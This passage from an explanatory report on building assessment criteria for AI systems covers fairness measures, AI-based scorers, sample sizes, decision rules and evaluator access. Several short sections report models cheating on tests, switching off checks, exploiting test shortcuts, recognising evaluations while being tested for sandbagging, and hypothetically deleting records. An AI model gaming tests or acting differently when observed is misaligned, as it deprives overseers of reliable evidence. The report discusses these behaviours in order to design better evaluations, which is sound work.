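- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of applicants who would repay but whom the software flags anyway.

These are linked by an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

It follows from the definitions. The software correctly flags a share p × TPR of the group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying p × TPR by this ratio gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1−p, the share who would repay, gives the false positive rate.

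Now suppose the lender has two groups of 2,000 applicants. Half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. The software has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.7 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Would default, flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Would repay | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Would repay, flagged | 175 | 70 |
| PPV | 700/875 = 0.8 | 280/350 = 0.8 |
| FPR | 175/1,000 = 17.5% | 70/1,600 = about 4.4% |

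An applicant in group A who would have repaid is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The lender can still truthfully say that flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups and that the software catches the same share of defaulters in each.

Better engineering can shrink this gap but can't remove it while the base rates differ, unless the software makes no false alarms. The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to group B's and keep the PPV at 0.8, but the software would then catch only 17.5% of group A's defaulters, compared with 70% of group B's.

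Even perfect predictions would not satisfy everyone. The hiring system described at the start made no errors but selected women at a lower rate than men. Here the lender accepts about 56% of group A and 83% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.68.

So a criterion has to name its fairness measure and justify it for the intended use. A good starting point is to ask which error does the harm. The lender's customers are harmed when they are refused a loan they would have repaid, so it makes sense to compare false positive rates. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, so the true positive rate is a better choice.

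The justification also has to cover the records used to calculate the measure. If "qualified" means that past managers gave someone a good rating, and those managers were prejudiced, then every error rate reflects their prejudice, and selection rates may be more informative. The lender's records are incomplete because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It therefore has to estimate its false positive rate or lend to some flagged applicants as an experiment.

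DecodingTrust-Fair, another benchmark in Desai's study, skips this step. It has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, sex, age and education, and scores the model on how much its predictions differ between groups. Real incomes also differ between groups, so a model that reflects those differences more accurately can get a worse fairness score. Requiring equal rates across groups may be reasonable when software decides who gets an interview, but it is odd when the task is to estimate people's incomes.

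### When another AI model does the scoring

Developers increasingly use another AI model to score a chatbot's answers for harmfulness or correctness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), tells evaluators to check an AI scorer against human judgements on a representative sample, but doesn't set a minimum level of agreement.

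The simplest figure is the percentage of answers on which the scorer and the humans agree. Like accuracy in the skin cancer example, it can reach 95% for a scorer that passes everything, if only 5% of the answers are harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the scorer that passes everything, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

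Kappa alone does not show which way the scorer errs. A report should also give the share of harmful answers the scorer catches and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose it catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. Among 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 70 harmful and 198 harmless answers. The developer would report a rate of about 2.7% when the true rate is 1%. Prediction-powered inference, a technique the International Network suggests, can correct such errors using a smaller human-scored sample.

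As with Pieces' summaries, the sample that humans check has to include answers that the scorer passed. The report should also state how often the humans agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only 80% of summaries, a scorer that matches one of them 95% of the time may have learned that physician's habits.

A single figure can hide the important error. Bean and colleagues checked their AI screening tool against human labels for 50 papers and reported an F1 score of 84%. F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show how many papers the tool wrongly excluded. Wrong inclusions did little damage because experts checked every paper the tool kept, but wrong exclusions were permanent. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost papers this way.

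AI scorers may also make different tests produce similar results. In three of the categories that Desai and colleagues studied, two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if both used an AI scorer. Once the researchers accounted for this, benchmarks that measured the same property no longer ranked models more similarly than benchmarks that measured different ones. Perhaps AI scorers reward a certain style of writing whatever the question. The tests with AI scorers also all used free-text answers, so the answer format may explain part of the similarity. Even so, the finding is a good reason to try a second scorer, preferably from another developer.

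Some scorers give evidence and reasoning for their scores. The one in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) gives six separate judgments for each property, with supporting excerpts, its reasoning and a confidence score. This gives a human reviewer more to check, although a wrong score can come with persuasive reasoning. Whatever the format, the criterion should require a fixed version of the scorer and fixed instructions, because changing either in effect changes the measure.

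### Leaked questions and models that notice a test

A model can score well by memorizing the answers if the test questions were in its training data. Bean and colleagues think such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, because public questions spread across the internet. Models do significantly worse on new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals. Developers can cause a similar problem without contamination if they keep adjusting their methods to do better on one benchmark.

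The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST has long done this in its face recognition tests, and in July 2026 it launched an AI testing programme that does the same. The programme will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Keeping most of the questions secret need not conflict with the rule that intended users must have access to the criteria, because users mainly need the definition, the measure, the method of choosing questions and a few examples. The assessor can inspect the full set in confidence, and the company can publish the old questions whenever it replaces them.

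Models can also cheat during a test, for example by looking up answers online or switching off a check that they would fail. The International Network recommends reading records of what the model did and blocking internet access unless the task needs it.

Models that detect a test and change their behaviour are a harder problem. The Network wants evaluators to report when a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model that writes nothing may still have detected the test. The problem matters most for claims about safe behaviour, since a model that behaves well only under test would pass. An assessor can reduce the risk by requiring test inputs from real use and comparing the test result with a sample of the system's actual work. If a chatbot gives one harmful answer per 1,000 in testing and five per 1,000 to customers, the test result does not support the claim, whatever the reason for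 the difference.

### What NIST asks of evaluators

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

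*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises draft guidance that asks evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. For each benchmark, they should record whether it measures the property directly or measures a proxy, something related that is easier to measure. The test should allow fair comparisons between models and resemble real use at a reasonable cost. Reports should include the uncertainty of each score and avoid claims that go beyond what was tested.

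NIST says benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people. Hospital summaries belong mostly to the second group, because their safety depends partly on what doctors and nurses notice. The Princeton researchers want the final version to treat reliability as a goal in its own right and to warn that one accurate run does not establish it.

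The International Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft. Several items repeat the checklist from Bean and colleagues almost word for word, so their review reached official guidance within about eight months. But the Network's guidance doesn't cover interpreting results or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though many safety claims are about that likelihood.

Both documents would help an assessor judge whether a company chose its measure carefully, but a lender would still have to choose and defend its own fairness measure.

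### One common measure or several

A common measure lets people compare products, as it has in face recognition, but everyone may settle on a poor one. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases, even though it seems to track reasoning ability.

Using the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, an English-language safety test might suit a chatbot for British customers but give a buyer very little information about one whose customers write in Spanish.

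Alternatively, companies can choose their own measures and disclose them. NIST moved in this direction in August 2026, when it released a draft method for organisations to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". Custom tests should fit each use better, but disclosing a measure does not reveal what the company left out. The lender could publish its equal PPVs and explain them clearly without mentioning the false positive rates.

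For yes-or-no decisions, a regulator could easily get most of the benefits of both by requiring four counts for each group: correct flags, wrong flags, people correctly left unflagged and people wrongly left unflagged. Anyone could then calculate all the fairness measures in the lender example, not just the one the company prefers. The criterion would still name a single measure for the pass mark and give the reason for choosing it. Very small groups might need merging to protect privacy, and the lender would have to say how it estimated the outcomes of people it refused.

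Free text has no equivalent set of four numbers. For now, the best a standards body can do for free text is probably to set a common definition and a short list of permitted measures, provided that each company records which measure it will use before seeing any results.

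## Setting the threshold, the sample and the decision rule

A hospital that decides to measure severe hallucinations per summary still has to set a limit, choose how many summaries to check, and decide what to conclude if the result falls close to the limit. These choices depend on each other, because a very strict limit may require checking more summaries than is practical.

### Where a threshold can come from

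A threshold set by law leaves the least to argue about. An assessor who tests a hiring tool against the four-fifths ratio does not have to justify 0.8, and the same figure applies to every employer. But few laws set numerical limits for AI systems, and a limit can stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply. US agencies adopted the four-fifths ratio in 1978, long before software conducted job interviews, as a rule of thumb for identifying employers to examine more closely.

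If no law sets a limit, the hospital can work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept:

maximum error rate = tolerable harms / (summaries × share of errors that staff miss × share of missed errors that cause harm)

Suppose the hospital produces 100,000 summaries a year, staff miss 20% of severe errors, and one missed error in ten harms a patient. If the hospital accepts at most one harm every five years, the limit on the severe error rate is 0.2 / (100,000 × 0.2 × 0.1), or 1 in 10,000. Anyone who disagrees with this figure can point to the input they dispute. The inputs are often guesses, though, and if staff miss 50% of errors, the limit tightens to 1 in 25,000. With the original 20% miss rate, a hospital ten times as large that accepted the same one harm in five years would need a limit of 1 in 100,000, although its patients have no greater claim to safety. Setting the tolerable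 harm per patient instead of per hospital avoids this problem.

Another option is to compare the tool with the doctors who used to write the summaries. This matches the decision the hospital faces, since a tool that makes half as many severe errors as doctors is an improvement even if its error rate looks bad on its own. But the assessor then needs two samples instead of one, and reviewers who don't know which summaries came from the tool. A human baseline can also be too lenient. Experts averaged about 65% on the GPQA science test, and few people would want a medical reference tool that is wrong a third of the time.

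Standards committees often set thresholds at levels that good products already meet, because companies will agree to them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies fingerprint and face logins, has both loosened and tightened its limits, according to the revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A 2017 draft allowed a system to reject 3% of genuine users, and a 2020 version raised this to 5%. The limit on how often a fake, such as a printed photograph, could fool the system fell from 20% for most types of fake to 7%, and a 2021 revision then added a lower grade with a 15% limit. Experience with real products presumably drove these changes. The weakness of this approach is that even the best available product may be too dangerous for the job.

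Finally, the assessor can ask users what they need. A ward manager may know that above a certain error rate, nurses would stop trusting the summaries and reread every record. Users' needs differ, so the alliance offers several grades, with limits on false acceptance of 1% and 0.01%. A bigger problem is that the users an assessor consults are often not the people at risk. For example, an employer might be content with a hiring tool that job applicants would reject.

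For most uses, harm analysis should probably set the limit, with the other figures used to check whether it is realistic. If no product can meet the limit, the hospital should add human checks or wait. Relaxing the limit would allow the harm that the analysis was meant to rule out.

A company can also publish its result without setting a pass/fail limit, which engineers regard as normal. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the UK's national accreditation service, explains that a laboratory need not declare a pass or fail unless the customer asks for one. The customer can then judge the result against its own needs. This suits face recognition, where a border agency and a phone maker want different limits and have engineers who can choose them, but it serves job applicants poorly because they usually can't choose which tool scores them. Whether or not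 the company sets a limit, it should publish the uncertainty of its result.

### How many cases a rare error requires

Generative AI works by sampling from probability distributions, and by default it comes with no guarantees of correctness, safety or fairness, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) notes. Nobody can determine a model's hallucination rate from its code, so the hospital has to check a sample of the model's outputs.

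If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance that n independent summaries contain none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of thumb from face recognition testing, and the 3 in it is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. Iyer (2015), a NIST statistician, considers the approximation satisfactory for about 30 or more cases. With 10 cases, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. In the trial where reviewers rated none of 100 AI-drafted summaries likely to cause severe harm, the upper bound is about 3%.

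By the same formula, the rewritten Pieces claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 would need 300,000 error-free summaries. If two physicians spend five minutes each on every summary, that is 50,000 hours of work. The limit of 1 in 10,000 from the harm analysis would still need 30,000 summaries.

One error makes the task much bigger. With one error allowed, the test needs an expected number of errors λ such that the chance of finding one or none is 5%:

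e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05

This gives λ = 4.74, so the hospital needs about 474,000 summaries. With two errors it needs about 630,000. The hospital has to choose its plan in advance, because stopping at 300,000 if it finds no errors and continuing to 474,000 if it finds one would give a tool exactly at the limit two chances to pass. The tool's overall chance of passing would then be about 7.6% instead of 5%.

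The test can also fail good products. A tool that makes one severe error per million summaries, a tenth of the claimed rate, still has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300,000. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing must either build an even better tool or pay for a larger test that allows a few errors.

All of this assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only a share s, the requirement becomes

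n = 3 / (s × limit)

If reviewers find 80% of errors (s = 0.8), the hospital needs 375,000 summaries. It can estimate s by planting known errors among the summaries. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, a cautious assessor would use the 95% lower bound of about 0.7, which raises the number of summaries needed to about 430,000. UKAS has a similar check for tests that rely on human judgement. In one of its examples, a laboratory may report the smell of a sample only if the examiner scores at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency test.

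A second reviewer should check every error labeled severe. If a physician wrongly gives that label to one harmless mistake, the hospital may think it needs another 174,000 summaries.

The factor of 3 applies to 95% confidence. It falls to 2.3 at 90% and rises to 4.6 at 99%. A precise estimate of the rate takes far more data than an upper bound. Under the "rule of 30", a tester needs about 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, this means about 3 million summaries. Iyer warns against testing until the thirtieth error appears, because the sample size is then random.

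Common outcomes are much cheaper to measure. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, gives the usual formula for estimating a share p to within a margin d, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

To show that a chatbot answers 93% of questions correctly, give or take 2 percentage points, an insurer needs about 625 questions.

### Why biometric tests can use fewer people

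The FIDO Alliance supports a claim of a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000 with 775 people. Testers compare each person with every other, which gives 775 × 774 / 2 = 299,925 comparisons. Software runs these quickly, and nobody has to read anything to judge the results because the correct answer is known for every pair. Summaries of patient records, by contrast, can't be paired with each other to make new test cases.

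The shortcut violates the 3/n rule's requirement that cases be independent. Each person appears in 774 comparisons, so someone with an unusually common-looking face could cause many errors. Iyer says that reusing people in this way cannot be mathematically justified for the rule of 30, and the same objection applies to the 3/n rule.

When a test produces errors, the FIDO Alliance uses a bootstrap to decide whether the system passes. The laboratory draws a new set of test subjects at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. The system passes if 80% of the recalculated rates fall below the limit. If the test produced no errors, every recalculated rate would be zero, so the alliance instead uses a version of the 3/n rule, with 1.61 in place of 3 for 80% confidence.

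The choice of 80% makes a real difference. The alliance simulated a test of 298,900 comparisons against a limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence required | Errors allowed | Measured rate that just passes |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 27 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 80% | 23 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 95% | 17 | 1 in 18,000 |

The alliance expects companies to build products much better than the limit so that they don't fail by bad luck, which may be why it accepts 80%. A hospital can't count on that margin if a company tests its product only once and advertises the result.

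Even this detailed document applies its 1 in 10,000 limit inconsistently. The summary table applies it to two grades called BioLevel 1+ and 2+, but a later passage applies it to BioLevel 2 and 2+. The table is right, because BioLevel 2 requires only 25 people, who provide 300 comparisons, and 300 comparisons without an error can't show a rate below about 1 in 190 at 80% confidence. Anyone who writes a criterion should do this calculation before publishing it.

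### A hiring ratio close to the limit

Suppose a hiring tool selects 35% of 300 women and 40% of 300 men. The impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875, comfortably above 0.8. But another 600 applicants would probably have given a different ratio. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a ratio on a logarithmic scale. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, the standard error (SE) of the logarithm of the ratio is

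SE = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

and the 95% interval runs from ratio × e^(−1.96 × SE) to ratio × e^(1.96 × SE). Here SE is 0.106, so the interval is about 0.71 to 1.08. The data are compatible with a tool that clearly breaches the four-fifths rule and with one that slightly favours women. The Eightfold figures for sex are far more conclusive. The same formula gives an interval of roughly 0.93 to 1.06, because the sample was larger and both groups had high rates.

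To find the group size that would put the one-sided 95% lower bound at 0.8, assuming equal groups and the same rates, solve for n:

n = 1.645² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] / [ln(0.875/0.8)]²

The result is about 1,130 women and 1,130 men. This sample gives the company only an even chance of passing, because the observed ratio is as likely to fall below 0.875 as above it. The company needs about 2,600 applicants per group for an 80% chance. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one type of job, although a vendor could pool data from several employers.

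If the claim is that the ratio was at least 0.8 among the 600 people who applied in 2025, the interval doesn't matter, because the assessor can count all of them without sampling and find that the ratio was 0.875. The interval matters when the company wants the result to describe the tool more generally, including how it will treat next year's applicants.

The FIDO Alliance's optional test for differences between demographic groups, which uses groups of 50 or more people, faces the same problem. The Alliance set the limit for each group at 6% false rejections, slightly looser than the 5% limit for the whole system in its stricter grades. In simulations, this kept the chance of wrongly singling out a group below 5%. This protects companies from failing by chance, but with such small groups, the test will miss some real differences.

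### Running the same prompt many times

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often run each prompt repeatedly. A tester who runs one prompt ten times learns a lot about that prompt but much less about the others that users might type, so the ten runs should not count as ten separate cases.

The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, measures the loss:

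design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. ρ is 1 if a prompt always gives the same result and 0 if knowing one run's result doesn't help to predict another's. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. With 200 prompts, 10 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 364 independent trials.

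| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 364 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 396 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

However many times the tester runs these 200 prompts, the equivalent never exceeds 400. New prompts are worth much more than new runs.

Correlation between runs can change a verdict. Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of 2,000 runs and the criterion requires a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 88%. If the runs are treated as independent, the lower bound is 88.9% and the system passes. If they are correlated enough to carry only as much information as 364 independent trials, the bound is 87.4% and the system fails.

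Recent papers suggest that the error is often large. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and found that intervals calculated over attempts were typically about 1.5 times too narrow. At that ratio, 75 attempts give about as much information as 33 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for such calculations, cites a 2024 paper by Miller which found that correct standard errors could be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

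Some auditors already calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, did this with 750 runs for each condition but only 50 prompts. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the minimum for standard corrections to work properly, so results from 15 tasks remain approximate even after the correction, as the data engineering study acknowledges.

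The correlation ρ varies from test to test, so a criterion shouldn't simply assume 0.5. NIST's statistical guide, NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, shows how to separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of the guide, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both a test about tables of data and a test of logical fallacies. On the table test, models tended to give consistent results for each question but did better on some questions than on others. Their results for each question were less consistent on the fallacies test, so repeated runs would add more information there.

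NIST also distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. With enough runs, a tester can reduce the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy almost to zero, but estimates of generalized accuracy have additional uncertainty from the choice of questions, which reruns can't remove. In NIST's comparison of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The insurer's customers will ask their own questions, so its claim is about generalized accuracy and needs the wider interval.

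Statistical models can save some of the expense by reducing the number of runs needed. NIST's preferred type, generalized linear mixed models, estimates how difficult each question is and often gives narrower intervals, but requires more assumptions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that another kind of model, using 5 runs per task, closely tracked results from 80. An assessor could accept such methods if the company checks their assumptions, but these methods can't make up for missing prompts.

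The average may also hide differences that matter to users. Two systems could both average 90% if one always fails on 10% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while the other fails 10% of the time on each task. The chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 90% for the first and 59% for the second. A hospital might prefer the first, because staff can learn which tasks to avoid. If consistency matters, the criterion should set a minimum for it, for example using pass^k, the chance of success on all of k attempts, as the data engineering study does.

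### Decision rules and who bears the risk

A decision rule turns a result and its uncertainty into a verdict. UKAS calls a pass or fail decision "worthless" if nobody considers the uncertainty at any stage. Accredited laboratories may not ignore the uncertainty, even when a customer asks them to.

The simplest rule compares the point estimate (the measured value) with the limit. Metrologists call this simple acceptance or "shared risk". If a product measures exactly at the limit, there is up to a 50% chance that its true value is on the wrong side. A stricter rule adds a guard band, a safety margin between the limit and the value a product must reach. The margin can be fixed or can grow with the uncertainty, as it does when a confidence bound must clear the limit.

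The table applies five rules to the hiring tool with an observed ratio of 0.875. It also shows approximately how each rule would treat two other tools, again with 300 people per group and a 40% selection rate for men.

| Rule for passing | Observed ratio of 0.875 | Chance that a tool with a true ratio of 0.75 passes | Chance that a tool with a true ratio of 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound is at least 0.8 | Passes | 88% | Almost 0 |
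| Point estimate is at least 0.8 | Passes | 28% | 1% |
| Point estimate is at least 0.85 (fixed guard band) | Passes | 13% | 5% |
| 80% lower bound is at least 0.8 | Just passes | 9% | 9% |
| 95% lower bound is at least 0.8 | Doesn't pass | 2% | 30% |

Each step down the table moves risk from applicants to the company. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, also states that under any pass/fail rule, reducing the consumer's risk always increases the producer's. Reducing both requires more data. ILAC adds that the recipient of a verdict takes the risk, because the recipient specifies the rule. This works for a factory that sends a gauge for calibration, but in hiring, the applicants bear much of the risk and have no say in the rule, which is a good reason for a regulator to write it.

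The top row puts the burden of proof on whoever accuses the tool. Police treat speeding this way in an example that ILAC cites, where an officer issues a ticket only if it is 99.9% certain that the driver exceeded the limit. This approach makes sense when the verdict is a punishment, but it rewards companies for testing on tiny samples, which give wide intervals that almost always reach 0.8. A company that advertises a tool as fair should have to show that it is, so one of the bottom two rows suits a public claim better.

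The wording therefore has to specify how the interval is compared with the target, as well as the confidence level. Lu describes an 80% interval as a more stringent test than a wider one. That is true if a product passes whenever its interval touches the target, as in the top row. If the whole interval has to clear the target, a lower confidence level makes the test easier.

An undecided zone avoids forcing a verdict when the data are weak. The tool passes if its 95% lower bound is at least 0.8, fails if its upper bound is below 0.8, and otherwise remains undecided. The tool with a ratio of 0.875 is undecided, and the tool with a true ratio of 0.75 is undecided about 86% of the time. ILAC allows finer labels, such as "conditional pass" for results that meet the limit but fall inside the guard band. In a UKAS example, an electronic part is accepted if the probability that it meets the specification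 is at least 95%, rejected if it is 90% or below, and set aside in between. By this method, the hiring tool would be rejected because its probability of meeting the limit is about 80%, so the verdict depends on the width chosen for the undecided zone.

The criterion must also specify what happens to an undecided system. If the employer can keep using it, applicants bear the risk in the meantime, and the employer has little reason to collect more data. A deadline for reaching a decision and a limit on retests would help. Without a limit, a tool with a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

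ILAC expects laboratories and customers to agree on the decision rule before measurement begins. This is especially important for the hiring tool. Its lower bound at 80% confidence is 0.8005, so a company that sees the data first can choose that confidence level and announce a pass.

### Materiality and levels of assurance

Brown says it is not settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample, or how the uncertainty of a probabilistic system relates to a material misstatement. The sample size can be calculated once a criterion sets the limit, the confidence level and the unit to sample. Relating uncertainty to misstatement requires distinguishing chance variation from mistakes.

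Suppose an insurer reports that its chatbot answered 930 of 1,000 questions correctly. The assessor draws a fresh sample of 1,000 and finds 915 correct answers. Two fair samples from the same chatbot would differ by at least this much about one time in five, so the difference isn't evidence of a misstatement. If the assessor instead regrades the original answers and finds that 15 of the 930 were wrong, the reported figure is misstated by 1.5 percentage points. Chance in sampling can't explain that difference, because both gradings cover the same answers.

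Whether that mistake is material depends on the limit. If the criterion requires a 95% lower bound of at least 91%, the mistake is material, because correcting it lowers the bound from 91.7% to 90.0% and the result no longer passes. If the limit is 80%, the mistake may not affect anyone's decision. A fixed materiality figure such as 1 percentage point would be too strict in the second case and could be too loose for a result very close to the limit. Under the FIDO Alliance rules, for example, a system with 23 errors in 298,900 comparisons is right at the limit, so a single misrecorded comparison could be material.

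Leaving out the uncertainty can also be a misstatement. An employer might reasonably act differently on "0.875" than on "0.875, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.08". If the criterion requires an interval, a report that counts 2,000 runs as 2,000 independent cases contains an error that the assessor should correct, even though every score is right.

These confidence levels are separate from the levels of assurance, which have no percentages. The 95% applies to what can be inferred about the system from the sample if the data are sound, while the assurance level describes how thoroughly the assessor has checked the data and the calculation. For reasonable assurance, the assessor might regrade several hundred summaries, trace them to patient records and rerun the analysis. For limited assurance, the assessor might interview staff and look for implausible figures. The criterion, including its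 95% confidence level, should be the same for both.

An assessor can therefore give reasonable assurance on an inconclusive result. In the opinion, the assessor would confirm that the company calculated the ratio and its interval properly and that the tool neither passes nor fails under the stated rule. This option would have helped in the first audit of TikTok, where KPMG reported a lack of evidence as a failure.

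### What sampling cannot settle

Random samples describe ordinary use, and attackers don't behave like ordinary users. If one prompt in 100,000 makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, a random test will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it and post it online. The FIDO Alliance warns that its false acceptance rate provides no information about dedicated attacks, and ISO/IEC (2021) excludes deliberate subversion from the scope of its main biometric testing standard. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's guidance on AI tests, also excludes red-team testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

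The alliance tests attacks separately. Laboratories try 14 types of fake on systems with 15 enrolled people, and each type must succeed no more than 7% or 15% of the time, depending on the grade. An AI criterion could follow this model by listing attack methods, the time testers get for each, and the highest acceptable success rate. It would cover only those methods. For face checks over the internet, attackers can also bypass the camera and feed in a deepfake video. The alliance sets no maximum success rate for this attack. It requires the company to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documents, so even a programme with detailed numerical limits relies on document review when it lacks a test.

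A tool's error rate can also change when conditions do. Suppose a summary tool makes errors in 1% of routine cases and 20% of complicated ones. At a hospital where 5% of cases are complicated, its overall error rate is about 2%. At a specialist hospital where 30% are complicated, the same tool has an error rate of 6.7%. A larger sample from the first hospital would only make the 2% estimate more precise. Reporting separate rates for routine and complicated cases would let the specialist hospital calculate its own overall rate, provided its complicated cases resemble those in the test.

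Some failures are so serious that no practical sample could show they are rare enough. If society could tolerate a certain catastrophe in at most one of a billion conversations, testers would need about 3 billion conversations without one. In biometrics, ISO/IEC 5152:2024 (*Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models*) describes a method that fits a curve to the highest similarity scores between different people and uses it to estimate the rate of scores somewhat higher than those observed. This can work because a false match is an extreme value of something testers measure in every comparison. A catastrophe caused by an AI agent may not be an extreme value of anything testers measure. For example, an agent might delete a hospital's records because of an unusual permission setting, and testers could not predict this from a million slightly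 wrong summaries.

When nobody can reliably estimate how often a model would attempt a harmful action, it is more useful to limit what a failure can do. For example, an assessor can check the claim "The summary tool has no permission to change or delete patient records" by inspecting the configuration and trying to bypass the restriction, without estimating how often the model would attempt a deletion.

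## Stating what evidence is required and how long a result holds

An assessor who wants to confirm that a summary tool cannot delete patient records has to see its permission settings, since no number of accurate summaries would confirm it. A criterion therefore has to list the evidence the assessor must examine, or the company will choose what to show.

### What the assessor needs to see

Suppose physicians check 30,000 of a hospital's summaries and find no severe hallucinations. That is enough to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries contain one, but only if the assessor saw the right evidence. Each row of the table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

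| The assessor sees | Strongest conclusion | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that the company selected | The summaries contain no obvious contradictions | Statements may be false, which nobody can tell without the patients' records |
| The matching patient records | Physicians found no severe hallucinations in these 30,000 summaries | The company may have selected short, simple stays |
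| Complete logs, from which the assessor draws the sample | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries in the logs contain a severe hallucination | The logs may mix two versions of the tool |
| The change history and the company's internal test records | The same is true of version 4.2, and the company's own tests do not contradict it | Staff may have written the records afterwards |
| Interviews with the staff who ran the tests | Staff describe the procedure that the records show | Staff may be concealing something |

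With information about training, an evaluator could also check whether the developer had trained the model on the test cases. Access to the model's internals would add very little, because the claim is about summaries, which the logs already contain.

An assessor's level of access to a model matters especially for a claim about what the model cannot do, such as "this model cannot help an amateur write a computer virus". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the assessor can only send prompts and read the outputs. If the model refuses every request, the assessor learns that the refusals work but not whether the model has the knowledge, unless the developer also supplies a version without refusal training. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal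 calculations and the option of training it further, which can bring out abilities that prompts miss. White-box access lets the assessor inspect and alter all of those calculations. Even with white-box access, the assessor can report only that a thorough search did not find the ability, which does not prove that the model lacks it.

Two tests described in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) show how much a conclusion can depend on what evaluators can see. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Initial results for GPT-5.4 suggested about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly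 if high scores might block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, so someone who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt them. But in 52% of samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was being tested.

Assessors also need enough time to design new tests and repeat failed ones. With three weeks or less, they lack that time and can usually find only obvious problems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside assessors had about one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

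### The four AI Assurance Levels

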